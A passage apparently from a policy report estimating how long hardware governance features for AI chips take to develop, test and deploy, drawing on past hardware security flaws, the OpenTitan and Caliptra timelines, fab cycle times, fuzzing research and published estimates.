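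Nvidia plausibly rushed the mining limiter, but there is no proof that it did. Smith described the mining boom as about six months old when the first bypass appeared, so if the boom prompted the limiter, Nvidia had only a few months to develop it. But the mistake was a failure to control which software Nvidia signed and released, and companies make that kind of mistake without a deadline too. A good precaution is to sign development drivers with a separate key that only laboratory cards accept. This would have to be in place before the first card shipped, and a rushed team tends to skip that kind of step.

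SGX's early flaws came from features that make processors fast or adjustable, while the 2025 flaws came from a decision about which attackers to defend against. More testing would not have reversed that decision, because testers compare a product with its threat model and don't count an attack as a failure if the threat model excludes it.

### Slow products that failed and rushed ones that held

Products developed without a deadline have also had serious security flaws, which suggests that haste isn't the main cause. In August 2024, Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of IOActive disclosed Sinkclose, a flaw in almost all the processors AMD had sold since 2006. The processors have a highly privileged mode for firmware, with a lock that should stop other software from changing its settings, but the lock didn't cover one of them. An attacker who already controlled the operating system could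 use this to run code in the privileged mode. AMD revised its designs many times in those 18 years, but each new generation inherited the flaw. AMD released fixes for its recent processors but not for many older ones. EUCLEAK similarly lasted 14 years and ROCA at least five, so a product's long time on the market doesn't show that anyone has looked for such flaws.

Games consoles have firm deadlines because their makers want them in shops before Christmas, and their security has to hold against owners who want to play pirated games.

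Hackers broke the security of Microsoft's first Xbox within a few months of its release in November 2001. According to the programmer Michael Steil, who analysed its security, the boot code relied on a behaviour of AMD's processors, but Microsoft had switched to an Intel processor that behaved differently. The switch came late in development, so this may be the clearest example of a hurried change causing a flaw. The Xbox 360 went on sale in 2005, and hackers published a hardware bypass of its secure boot in 2011. The Xbox One followed in November 2013, again in time for Christmas, and its secure boot went at least ten years without a published bypass. Microsoft was under much the same commercial pressure each time, but by 2013 it had learned from the security failures of two consoles, and it designed the Xbox One assuming that the buyer would attack the hardware.

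Nintendo's Switch has done less well. It uses a general-purpose Nvidia chip that had been on the market for about two years when the console launched in 2017. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the chip's read-only boot code, and Nintendo could fix the flaw only in newly made consoles.

Apple's iPhones have a similar history to Microsoft's consoles. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the read-only boot code of iPhones released from 2011 to 2017. Apple couldn't patch the flaw in those phones, but the chips it introduced in 2018 don't have it. The Operation Triangulation attack got past another protection in the newer chips but didn't break secure boot. Apple releases phones on a nearly fixed yearly schedule, and it improved their secure boot over several generations.

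A first governance feature won't have been through years of attacks by outsiders. A company can partly make up for this by reusing a root of trust that has, but the meter and the other new circuits will still be a first attempt.

### Why a list of failures misleads

These cases can't show how often hurried features fail, because three of the four are well known for having failed. Suppose companies had built 100 security features, 30 of them in a hurry. If half of the hurried ones and 40% of the others failed, there would be 15 hurried failures and 28 unhurried ones. Haste would have raised the failure rate by ten percentage points. But someone who collected only famous failures of hurried features would have 15 examples, and might conclude that hurried features always fail.

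The record also reflects how much attention each feature drew, since a feature that nobody has tried to attack can look as strong as one that has withstood years of attempts. Clipper had angered many cryptographers, and Blaze had a sample card to work with. Miners had money at stake. But HDCP's master key did not become public until nine years after Crosby and colleagues showed how weak the scheme was, and Felten noted in 2006 that pirates had no affordable way to record the video it protected.

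Mandated features are often new and designed partly in secret, and they restrict people who didn't ask for them. If they fail more often than ordinary features, these differences make it hard to tell how much of that is due to the deadline.

A fairer test would take a whole class of products, such as every major games console since 2000, record how long each company spent on security, and only then check which consoles hackers broke. That would give perhaps 15 cases, and companies rarely publish when their security work began.

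Individual cases can still disprove general claims. The Xbox One shows that a product with a fixed launch date can have strong secure boot, and Sinkclose shows that 18 years may not be enough to find a flaw. In both Clipper and HDCP, somebody worried about cost or convenience set a limit early (128 bits for Clipper, 10,000 gates for HDCP), and the security had to fit within it. Outside review is most useful before such limits are set, because afterwards even a reviewer who spots the problem may be unable to get it changed.

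## How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took

Most chip companies keep their schedules, bug lists and security reviews private, so it is hard to find out how long careful work on a security feature takes. The best public records are those of the two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra. They show when each version came out and which faults the developers already knew about. Either design could also serve as the root of trust for a governance feature. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduced Caliptra as a reusable block for processors, GPUs and accelerators, developed with AMD, Google and Nvidia.

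### From OpenTitan's start to its first product

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, the non-profit in Cambridge, England, that hosts the project. The first design, Earl Grey, is a small security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor. The dates below come from OpenTitan's own timeline, lowRISC's *A major milestone for OpenTitan* (2023), Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), OpenTitan's *Earlgrey-PROD.M2* and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

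| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Work begins | – |
| November 2019 | Public launch of the project | About 12 to 22 |
| April 2023 | Freeze of the feature list | 41 |
| June 2023 | Design freeze and tape-out of engineering samples | 2 |
| February 2024 | Validated chips | 8 |
| April 2024 | Settled feature list for the production chip | 2 |
| February 2025 | Start of production | 10 |
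| March 2026 | Announcement of sale in Chromebooks | 13 |

*Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment with the Silicon* (2023), a lowRISC press release from November, dates Earl Grey's tape-out to June 2023. The company may have been using the word "tape-out" loosely. When Google announced the freeze on 15 June, the design still had to go through layout, so the factory may not have received the finished files until some weeks later. OpenTitan's timeline has a heading "Earl Grey tapeout" for November 2023, but the text below it describes a different design, for use inside larger chips.

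lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project to Reach Commercial* (2024) announced validated chips on 13 February 2024, eight months after the design freeze. Google announced a product with the chip in it 25 months after that release. lowRISC also mentioned in the release that an updated Earl Grey was still to come, so the validated chips were samples of a design that the partners already intended to change.

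### What was unfinished when the design froze

Google said in June 2023 that tests covered more than 90% of each block and of the whole chip, and that over 40,000 tests ran every night. Coverage is the share of the design's code and functions that the tests exercise. But two weeks later, OpenTitan's *Releases* listed two blocks out of 35 that fell short. The USB block had 76% coverage and passed just under half of its tests. The debug module had 82% coverage and passed 72% of its tests. OpenTitan's engineers knew about both shortfalls, wrote down how they would manage the risk and went ahead.

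That was probably a sensible decision for engineering samples. It would be less sensible for a chip about to ship with a governance feature, because the debug module is one of the parts an owner would attack first.

The checks on clock crossings were unfinished too. Different parts of a chip run on different clocks, and a signal that passes between them can arrive at a bad moment and be misread. One automatic check for such mistakes found no errors a few days before the release, but last-minute fixes brought back 67 analysis errors. OpenTitan did not clear them, citing limits on staff and tools. The later change list for the production chip includes a clock-crossing bug in the life-cycle controller, the circuit that decides whether debug access is open. The check is meant to catch this kind of bug, though nothing shows that leaving it unfinished was to blame.

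The June 2023 notes also list known issues that the engineers would leave in the hardware and work around in software:

- After waking from deep sleep, one data connection could contain unexpected data. The same connection did not always run at the speed that software had set.
- The circuit that watches analogue inputs could get stuck in a mode that used much more power.
- A missing interrupt meant that software had to keep checking for incoming data, because the engineers had run out of time to add it. OpenTitan blames "schedule constraints".

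None of these would let an owner cheat, and the second one no longer affects the production design. But OpenTitan's engineers dropped a feature to meet a schedule in 2023, even though they had no treaty or launch deadline.

### What happened in the next 25 months

The production chip is a substantially revised design. Some changes in the April 2024 list were repairs. For instance, some alarms from the circuit that distributes random numbers weren't reaching the chip's central alarm handler, and the processor used for public-key cryptography could misinterpret certain life-cycle signals. OpenTitan doesn't say which of these faults were found on real chips and which in simulation.

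Other changes made physical attacks harder. The encryption circuits use masking, which mixes secret values with random numbers so that measurements of the chip's power use reveal less. The generator that supplied those numbers was simple enough for an attacker to search through its possible states, so the engineers replaced it with a small cipher. They also changed the signal that turns on lockstep, in which a second copy of the processor repeats every instruction to catch faults. The signal had been a single bit, which one well-aimed fault might have flipped, so they widened it to four bits.

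A third group of changes had little to do with faults. The engineers saved space, added longer hash functions and improved several connections. This made the product better and cheaper but reopened testing that had been nearly finished. OpenTitan grades the design verification of each block from V0 to V3. At the 2023 freeze, 31 of the 35 blocks were graded between V2 and V3. In April 2024, heavily changed blocks were guaranteed only to meet V1. A team that refused new features after the first samples could probably have reached production sooner, though outsiders can't tell how much sooner.

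In The Stack's *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark*, Dominic Rizzo, one of the project's founders, says the chip contains countermeasures that academics had published only the year before. He says academics also helped get secure boot with quantum-resistant signatures into the first versions. So adding these signatures probably doesn't explain much of the delay after February 2024, although the engineers did move the keys for them into fuses for the production chip.

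The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked both the engineering samples and the production chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that staff etched and milled chips open, measured their emissions, and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause faults. They assumed a very strong attacker with the chip in hand, which is the right assumption for a governance feature. The laboratory site holds a Common Criteria certificate at EAL7, which doesn't cover the chip.

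Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the work led to several hardening measures that benefit "future tape-outs", so some of them seem to have come too late for the first production chip. Neither announcement lists the weaknesses the laboratory found, so a verifier would want the full report.

The final 13 months are the hardest to explain. When production began, Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) promised large volumes that spring, Chromebooks later in the year and data-centre use shortly afterwards. The firmware for provisioning and ordinary use was still to come. Google did not announce the Chromebooks until March 2026, when it expected data-centre use later that year. It hasn't said whether the chip, the firmware or the laptops' launch dates caused the delay.

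The number of changes to the project's shared code is a rough guide to the effort involved. There had been about 20,000 when the design froze in June 2023 and 29,200 by March 2026, so nearly a third came after the freeze. Some of those were for other chips, but a budget based on most of the engineers leaving after tape-out would still have been far too low.

### Caliptra's releases

Caliptra appears to have moved faster. The four companies announced it in October 2022, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 1.0 to February 2024, 16 months later. NCC Group audited a preliminary version in between. Version 1.1 followed in September 2024 with bug fixes, and version 2.0 in April 2025 with a larger set of functions, including debug unlocking and control of fuses.

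The roadmap scheduled Caliptra 2.1 for September 2025, and the hardware design came out in mid-October. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), from Microsoft, describes the checks on each release. Other engineers review the test plan, outside firms try to prove parts of the design correct, and the founding companies' own teams also test it. The design must also pass its clock-crossing checks, which OpenTitan's first samples did not.

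These checks still missed flaws. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes one that let new firmware for a neighbouring processor bypass Caliptra's check during an update. The mistake was in updatable firmware, so chips already in use can receive the correction. The project reserved an identification number for the flaw on 8 April 2026 and made the flaw public on 23 June, 11 weeks later. The same process took eight weeks for the boot-code flaw that became public in August.

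Caliptra's 16 months and OpenTitan's five years measure different things. OpenTitan's partners had to deliver a chip, while Caliptra's developers deliver a design for others to build. Caliptra's developers also started later and borrowed from OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance's *New open source IP tools and verification flows for Caliptra 2.0* (2024) notes that Caliptra reuses several of OpenTitan's circuits. Some of the hardest parts are left to the companies that adopt Caliptra, which have to supply their own memory, fuses and noise source.

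Much less is public about finished chips. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported early on that Google and Microsoft wanted the block in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. In April 2024, *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) described companies as still integrating it. One named example is Axiado, which offers Caliptra 1.0 in a security chip for servers. Axiado has shown its version working with two generations of AMD server processors and added its own circuit for giving each chip a unique identity.

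### Why a block follows the larger chip's calendar

A separate security chip like Earl Grey can have its own tape-out, so its makers can correct it whenever they can afford to, but a block inside an AI chip is manufactured only with the rest of the chip.

The complete Caliptra subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, and leaving out memory, that is equivalent to under 0.01% of the 140 billion transistors in Microsoft's Maia 200. No company will readily delay the rest of a chip for such a small block.

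A company might have planned in early 2025 to freeze its AI chip design that September and use Caliptra 2.1. The hardware design arrived a month late, so the company could have either delayed the entire chip or gone back to version 2.0. OSV's record suggests that the first 2.1 release of the boot code came even later, around February 2026. If the company had waited for that release and then manufactured the chip, it would have learned of the boot-code flaw in August 2026, when the flaw was already in the chip's read-only memory and could not be corrected until the next stepping.

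Problems elsewhere in the AI chip can also delay testing of the root of trust. If the power supply or the memory controller keeps the chip from starting reliably, nobody can test the noise source or burn the fuses, however good the root of trust is.

### What reuse saves and what each chip repeats

The best evidence on reuse is Darjeeling, the version of OpenTitan designed to go inside larger chips. The project released an early version in November 2023, five months after the Earl Grey freeze. Rivos, an AI chip start-up, then adapted it for its own chips. In October 2025, Rivos announced that it had provisioned the integrated root of trust during chip production. OpenTitan's timeline labels this "Darjeeling tapeout", but the tape-out must have been earlier, because a factory can provision only chips that already exist.

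The time from early design to provisioning was therefore 23 months. Earl Grey took more than five years from public launch to the start of production. Reuse clearly helped, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much, because Rivos's engineers had started before November 2023 and had helped build the original. Provisioning also does not mean that a product is on sale.

Darjeeling is not an exact copy of Earl Grey either. Earl Grey's processor runs at 100 MHz, while OpenTitan gives 1 GHz as an example for Darjeeling on a recent manufacturing process. Circuits that were fast enough at 100 MHz need checking again at 1 GHz, and timing faults may appear for the first time.

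| Work | What a new chip can reuse | What its makers must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Most of the root of trust | Connections to the rest of the chip, and timing at the new speed |
| Design verification | Test programs and past results | Tests of the combined design, and all tests of the meter or location report |
| Boot code | Source code and earlier audits | A review of every change before the code becomes permanent |
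| Noise source and fuses | General experience | Measurements on first silicon, including ageing |
| Physical attacks | Fraunhofer's test methods and OpenTitan's open test catalogue | Attacks on the final stepping |
| Provisioning | Written procedures | Factory equipment, keys and an identity for every chip |

Adopters who pay for lowRISC membership also receive test reports and, at higher levels, certification documents and tape-out checklists, according to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable*. These should spare a new team many first-time mistakes.

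Most of this time is saved before tape-out. OpenTitan took about five years to reach that point, and much of that went into one-off work on inventing tools, test programs and a way for rival companies to share a design. A company that adopts the result may avoid most of those five years. The 33 months from design freeze to first sale are harder to avoid. They went largely on samples, revisions, testing against physical attacks, and production, all of which a new chip has to go through in some form.

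OpenTitan's second generation suggests the same thing. Earl Grey 2 uses a newer manufacturing process and a different kind of permanent storage in place of flash memory and fuses. Google had begun work on a second chip by March 2026, and lowRISC says in *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* that it expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027. If the remaining steps took as long as they did the first time, the chip would go on sale in spring 2030. An experienced team should be faster, but even with a working predecessor it needs well over a year for the design.

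### Where the comparison breaks down

Earl Grey is a small, slow chip made on an older process. Its partners could treat the first manufacturing run as a trial and then redesign large parts of the chip. Doing the same would be much more expensive for an AI chip maker. More things can also disturb an AI chip's root of trust, such as large swings in power use when a training run starts or stops. For these reasons, a governance feature would probably take longer than OpenTitan's 33 months.

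Neither project had to convince a rival that its chips could be trusted. Google helped to design OpenTitan, buys the chips and will run many of them in its own buildings. Fraunhofer's testers worked with the design teams and received special test firmware from lowRISC. An open design would help a foreign verifier, who could read it without asking permission, but the verifier would still have to establish that the chips match it. Neither project has had to build a meter or prove a chip's location.

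An emergency could shorten this timeline. In 2023, Rizzo said in Duo's *OpenTitan chips are on the horizon* that the project had taken five years and "quite a bit of investment", but OpenTitan was a commercial partnership with no emergency to speed it up. Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that makes the chip, told The Stack that it regarded OpenTitan as a long-term product. A government in a hurry could pay for more engineers, more test equipment and priority at the factory, and it wouldn't need to wait for the next season's laptops.

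The 25 months between validated chips and the first product include an unknown amount of waiting and some work on features that a governance project could leave out, so such a project could complete this stage in less time.

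## Building the schedule: which steps can be shortened and which cannot

Whether a bigger budget can shorten a step after tape-out depends on what sets the step's length. Some steps are limited by the speed of a factory or a physical process. Others consist of a known amount of work, which more people or more chips can finish faster. The rest depend on finding a flaw that nobody knew about, and no one can predict how long that will take.

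| What sets the length | Step | Usual time | Effect of more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics or the factory | Making wafers at 2 nanometres | About 120 days | Some, if the factory sells priority |
| Physics or the factory | Packaging and sorting chips | About a month (an assumption) | Little |
| Physics or the factory | Ageing test on hot chips | 1,000 hours, or six weeks | None |
| People and chips | Restart tests of the noise source | Five weeks on one test bench | Under four days on ten benches |
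| People and chips | Three million chip-days without a false lockout | Eight years on 1,000 chips | 30 days on 100,000 chips |
| Discovery | Explaining one difficult bug | Up to about three weeks at IBM | Little |
| Discovery | Outside review | Five and nine months for Google's two reviews of Intel's TDX | Some, if the extra reviewers use different methods |

A pilot belongs partly to the second group and partly to the third, because testing more chips speeds up the search for isolated false lockouts but not for faults that stop every chip at once. Certification queues don't fit any of the groups. Most of the wait is administrative, so a government could shorten it by moving a chip to the front of its own queue.

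### Time in the factory

A factory builds a chip one patterned layer at a time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, and 0.8 days at the best factories. Newer processes have more layers, so their wafers take longer.

| Process | Layers | Days to make a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 40–50 | About 40 |
| 14 and 10 nanometres | 60 | About 60 |
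| 7 nanometres | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| 5 nanometres | 100 | About 100 |
| 2 nanometres | Not given | About 120 |

The 7- and 5-nanometre figures are forecasts from an older article. The 5-nanometre forecast also assumes that factories would not use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints fine patterns in fewer steps. Factories have since adopted it, but the machines are expensive and slow. According to SemiAnalysis, a wafer made on the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, needs 30 to 35 exposures in these machines.

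The 2-nanometre figure comes from *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises to cut the usual 120 days to 50 by processing every wafer individually, and to 15 for urgent orders. It planned to begin mass production only in 2027, so it has not yet demonstrated this for a customer. If it succeeds, that would suggest that wafers normally spend most of the 120 days waiting for a free machine or for the rest of their batch.

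Given these times, a respin on a leading process takes longer than general estimates suggest. *Chat Debugging* allows up to two months for remaking a chip. With 120 days for the wafers, a month for packaging, and two months for the redesign and retesting, a full respin takes about seven months. A metal-layer respin on wafers that the factory has held back might save two months.

### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

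Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. It is easy to spread over many machines, so money should speed it up more than other ways of finding flaws. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much extra machines help by running two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

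They simulated the extra machines. They defined "twice the machines" as twice as many inputs per minute, so they could take the records of long runs and halve every time stamp. A two-hour run on one machine then counts as a one-hour run on two. This leaves out the effort of coordinating the machines, so the real effort would be higher.

For known flaws the result is what one would expect, since twice the machines find them in half the time. Finding additional flaws in the same time is much harder. Their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines:

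additional flaws ≈ b × log₂(machines)

where b is the number of flaws that each doubling adds. On 25 programs with one known flaw each, this formula explained more than 97% of the variation in the average results. If b is 1, finding one more flaw takes twice as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. A company that wants the number of new flaws it finds each month to rise steadily must therefore increase its machines exponentially.

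Suppose, for example, that a program has four flaws, which appear once in a million, a billion, a trillion and a thousand trillion inputs. A machine that tries a million inputs a second finds the first in about a second, the second in about 17 minutes, the third in about 12 days and the fourth in about 32 years. A thousand such machines find the first three within about 17 minutes, but still need about 12 days to find the fourth.

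Two other papers support this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the fuzzer reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power of the time spent searching, t. If that rate is proportional to 1/t, the total number of flaws found also grows with the logarithm of t.

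In Böhme and Falk's model, machines and time are interchangeable. Four machines find as much in three months as one finds in a year, so a company can shorten fuzzing by adding machines. An attacker can use more time instead. Someone who fuzzes a chip's firmware for six years, on as many machines as the manufacturer used for three months, does 24 times as much fuzzing, or about 4.6 doublings. If each doubling adds half a flaw, the attacker should expect to find about two that the manufacturer missed. The manufacturer could have found them in its three months with 24 times as many machines, which may be affordable for a small piece of firmware.

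### How far this applies to chips

The result probably applies best to fuzzing firmware and to the random tests that engineers run on real chips. Both work by trial and error, so more chips mean more trials per minute. But a fuzzer normally detects a flaw when the program crashes, and a meter that reads low doesn't cause a crash. Testers need an independent count to compare with the meter's reading, or they will miss the error even if they run the tests on a thousand chips.

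Physical attacks are partly a search too, because the attacker has to find the right place, moment and strength for a laser pulse. Extra effort probably brings diminishing returns here as well. But each trial needs equipment and skilled staff, and may ruin the chip, so running more trials at once means adding laboratories.

The comparison is weakest for people who review a design for mistakes. Böhme and Falk's result applies to using one fuzzer more and more heavily, whereas a new reviewer may have a new idea. On Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip, IOActive used an ion beam to read stored bits that many more months of voltage faults would not have revealed. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* presents a model in which the simplest fuzzers stop finding flaws after a few months, while three more creative kinds of search still find them after ten years. These results are modeled, not measured, but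 they also suggest that once a method has stopped finding flaws, a company gains more by switching to a different method than by doubling its use of the old one.

### Three schedules from tape-out

In the schedules below, month 0 is tape-out or, for firmware on existing chips, the day the first complete version runs. Each schedule ends when the parties begin to rely on the feature, and none includes the time to design it. The table assumes five months for each manufacturing run (four for wafers and one for packaging), two months before a new chip runs reliably with its security functions on, and a five-month outside review, like Google's second review of TDX. It also assumes a pilot of 100,000 chips with no false lockouts. The remaining lengths are rough assumptions.

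| Step | Firmware on an existing root of trust | New block with one respin | Same block, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manufacturing run | None | Months 0–5 | Months 0–5 |
| Bring-up | None | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Validation, and any redesign | 0–1 | 7–10 | 7–9 |
| Respin | None | 10–15 | Removed |
| Retest of the new stepping | None | 15–16 | Not needed |
| Production run | None | 16–21 | 9–14 |
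| Outside review | 0–5 | 16–21 | Removed |
| Firmware fixes, provisioning and installation | 5–6 | 21–22 | 14–15 |
| Pilot | 6–7 | 22–23 | Removed |
| Reliance begins | Month 7 | Month 23 | Month 15 |

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets the end date, so a delay to any of them delays the finish. For firmware, it runs through the outside review, the fixes and the pilot. For the new block, it is mostly manufacturing, which takes 15 of the 23 months. The ageing tests aren't on it, because the six weeks of heating can run alongside other work on each stepping.

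Removing the respin, the review and the pilot saves eight months, but very unevenly:

| Step removed | Months saved | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Respin | 7 | Hardware bugs that firmware can't work around, including known mistakes in the boot code |
| Outside review | 0 | Weaknesses the designers never considered, and openings for side-channel and fault attacks |
| Pilot | 1 | Rare false lockouts, mistakes in provisioning, and timing errors that appear only on real data-centre networks |

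The review adds no time to the schedule here because it runs while the factory makes the production chips. Starting production before the reviewers finish is a risk, because if they find a serious flaw in the boot code in the last week, the company needs another respin and production run, and the end date slips by about a year. Earlier reviews of the design files and first silicon reduce this risk and leave only physical attacks on the final stepping to test in this period. A nine-month review, like Google's first review of TDX, would extend the schedule to 27 months if it started at month 16.

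It is also optimistic to assume only one respin. Under the earlier assumptions about success rates, projects need an average of 1.9 extra spins, which at seven months each would bring the total to about 29 months. OpenTitan, a much simpler chip, took 33 months from design freeze to first sale.

Faster manufacturing would save time without removing any tests. If wafers took 50 days to make instead of 120, the first run and the respin would together take over four and a half months less, and the feature would be ready after about 18 months. The shorter production run wouldn't bring the end date forward, because the company would still be waiting for the review. On this faster schedule, dropping the review would save about two months, so the company would be more tempted to skip it.

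Firmware is the only one of the three that fits the one-year limit in the Chip Security Act, and it leaves five months for writing the code. Even without a respin, review or pilot, the new block would miss the deadline by three months. But testing the firmware more thoroughly won't make the keys and boot code underneath it any harder to attack than they were when the chip was made. If reviewers find that an owner can extract the key, more work on the firmware won't make that chip safe to rely on.

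### How published estimates compare

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work. Ansari, citing the full report, writes that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have that security.

The lower estimate of 18 months is shorter than the 23 months that the careful schedule takes after tape-out. A company that skipped the respin, review and pilot would have three months left to design the feature. The lower estimate therefore probably covers development alone, or depends on existing circuits needing little change. Four years would leave about two years for design, which is more realistic. CNAS calls for substantial testing before anyone relies on the chips against an opponent, but it expects much of that testing to be done in stages, with early versions already in use.

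Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give separate estimates for different designs:

| Design | Estimated time | What the estimate says about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added beside an AI chip, for location checks | One to two years, then about a year to mass-produce and fit | Gives no separate time for it |
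| New AI chips with better security | At least two years | Includes extensive testing and mutual confidence that nobody has planted a backdoor |
| General-purpose version of the added processor and enclosure | Two to five years | Names checking the secure processor as a main difficulty |

They have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. For instance, they assume that governments will be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their two-year minimum for new chips is only one month longer than the 23-month schedule, which doesn't include design, so it is achievable only if the design is nearly ready or the tests go unusually well.

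The estimate for an added processor is shorter partly because that processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so a company could make it on an older process. Two manufacturing runs at 28 nanometres, including a month of packaging for each, take slightly less time than one at 2 nanometres. The company could then have time for a second respin. It would also have to develop the enclosure, which needs its own physical testing.

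Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) develop this design further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The processor could also block the AI chip unless its owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. Under this plan, testing continues after sale. That is reasonable for firmware, but it doesn't help with a weak enclosure, which someone would have to replace by hand.

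Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a longer estimate of 6 to 12 years from early 2026 for fully tamper-proof hardware. It reads CNAS's full report as allowing four to eight years for such hardware, but only months for a firmware version. It then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres. Tamper-evident modules fitted to existing chips, combined with inspections, could be ready in three to eight years. The paper presents these times as feasible rather than likely, and notes that work on the enclosed-processor design has stalled for lack of funding.

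The estimates differ mainly because they use different endpoints: a working design, a chip that has survived physical attack, or a fleet in which most chips have the feature. These may be years apart, so anyone who quotes an estimate should say which endpoint it uses.

### Why flaws can take years to surface

The next table lists flaws already described and the time between a product's first sale and the flaw becoming public.

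| Flaw | Time on sale | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Constant random numbers in AMD's Ryzen 3000 | About a week | Popular software stopped working |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Less than a month | Nvidia released an unrestricted driver by mistake |
| RP2350 secure boot and key storage | About five months | A prize and a paid review |
| Zero values from AMD's Zen 5 | 1.2 years | A stress test under heavy memory load |
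| Theft of attestation keys from Intel's SGX | About 3 years | Research on how processors run instructions ahead of time |
| Undocumented registers in Apple's chips | About 5 years | An investigation of a spying campaign |
| ROCA, weak keys from Infineon's library | At least 5 years | Patterns in public keys |
| checkm8, in iPhone boot code | 8 years | One researcher's work on the boot code |
| EntrySign, in AMD's microcode checks | About 8 years | Google's researchers recovered a key from an old processor |
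| PKfail, test keys in PCs | 12 years | A private key on a public website |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon's signing code | 14 years | Measurements of a chip's emissions |
| Sinkclose, in AMD processors | 18 years | Research on a privileged processor mode |

Seven of the 12 flaws took at least five years to become public, but a review can be shorter than that because probably nobody was looking in the right place for most of that time. Once somebody did look, the work could be quick. Breaking the first 103 keys from Taiwan's smartcards took 45 minutes of computing, and the Caliptra audit took 30 person-days. If Infineon had delayed releasing its library for another five years without giving it to new reviewers, the ROCA flaw would probably still have gone undetected.

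The delays can also exaggerate how long reviewers need, because they include time for vendors to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The researchers who found ROCA told Infineon eight months before they told the public. Some flaws could be found only with a method that nobody had developed when the product went on sale, so a longer review at that time might not have caught them.

In other ways, the table understates the problem. It omits flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which will have the longest delays. An attacker may also know about a flaw well before the public does, as happened with Apple's registers.

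A planner should therefore budget review by person-months and by the number of different methods the reviewers will use. Time on the market is a poor substitute for either, although it does help reveal faults that depend on age or a particular date.

### What AI tools change

AI tools can speed up the engineering in a schedule, but they can't make the wafers arrive sooner. In the 23-month schedule for a new block, manufacturing takes 15 months, installation and the pilot take two, and bring-up, diagnosis, redesign and retesting take the other six. If AI halved those six months, the feature would be ready in 20 months, and even if it eliminated them, the feature would take 17.

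Avoiding the respin would save seven months, so AI tools could save the most time before tape-out, by finding mistakes while engineers can still correct them in the design files. The tools would have to find nearly all the serious mistakes, since one is enough to force a respin. The 2026 case study of an encryption circuit showed that AI-assisted design still needs random tests.

Debugging after manufacture is a promising use for chatbots. *Chat Debugging* cites an estimate that debugging takes 35–50% of the time on a typical chip project, and notes that people rarely think of more than a few possible causes for a failure. The study looked at undergraduates who could use chatbots in a 30-minute exam on finding faults in analogue circuits. The chatbots gave well-informed answers and sensible suggestions, but they had trouble interpreting images of circuits and sounded overconfident.

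The students took their exams in 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so those weaknesses may already be smaller. A model can suggest 50 causes for a bad signature in a minute, but they still have to be tested on the chip. If the model can control an automated test bench, it could test many of them overnight, which might turn a three-week search into a few days. It would save much less time on a fault that appears only after weeks of heating. The NSF workshop report found little research on AI for this stage of chip development, so it would be risky to plan around such savings before trying the tools on a real chip.

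Outside review could gain more from AI, because boot code, firmware and circuit designs are all text that a model can read, and reading them takes no factory time. An AI reviewer could read all the passages that Caliptra's auditors had no time for, leaving human reviewers to focus on confirming its findings and on physical attacks. Those attacks still need a laboratory and chips of the final stepping, although AI can help analyse the measurements.

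Attackers can use the same tools. If the design is closed, the manufacturer has an advantage because it works from the source files, while an outsider starts from a finished chip. An open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra removes that advantage, since both sides can read the same code. Böhme and Falk's result is mildly reassuring because it implies that once the manufacturer has used a tool heavily and fixed what it found, an attacker with the same tool must do far more testing to find the next flaw.

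That protection lasts only until a better tool comes out. A new AI model may quickly find flaws that the old one had little practical chance of finding, and whoever first uses it on a chip will find the easy ones. A chip that passes the best available review in 2026 may still be running in 2032, with boot code that nobody can change. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* predicts that creative AI systems will keep finding new flaws, leaving more for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that mechanisms designed against today's threats would withstand attacks by superintelligent AI.

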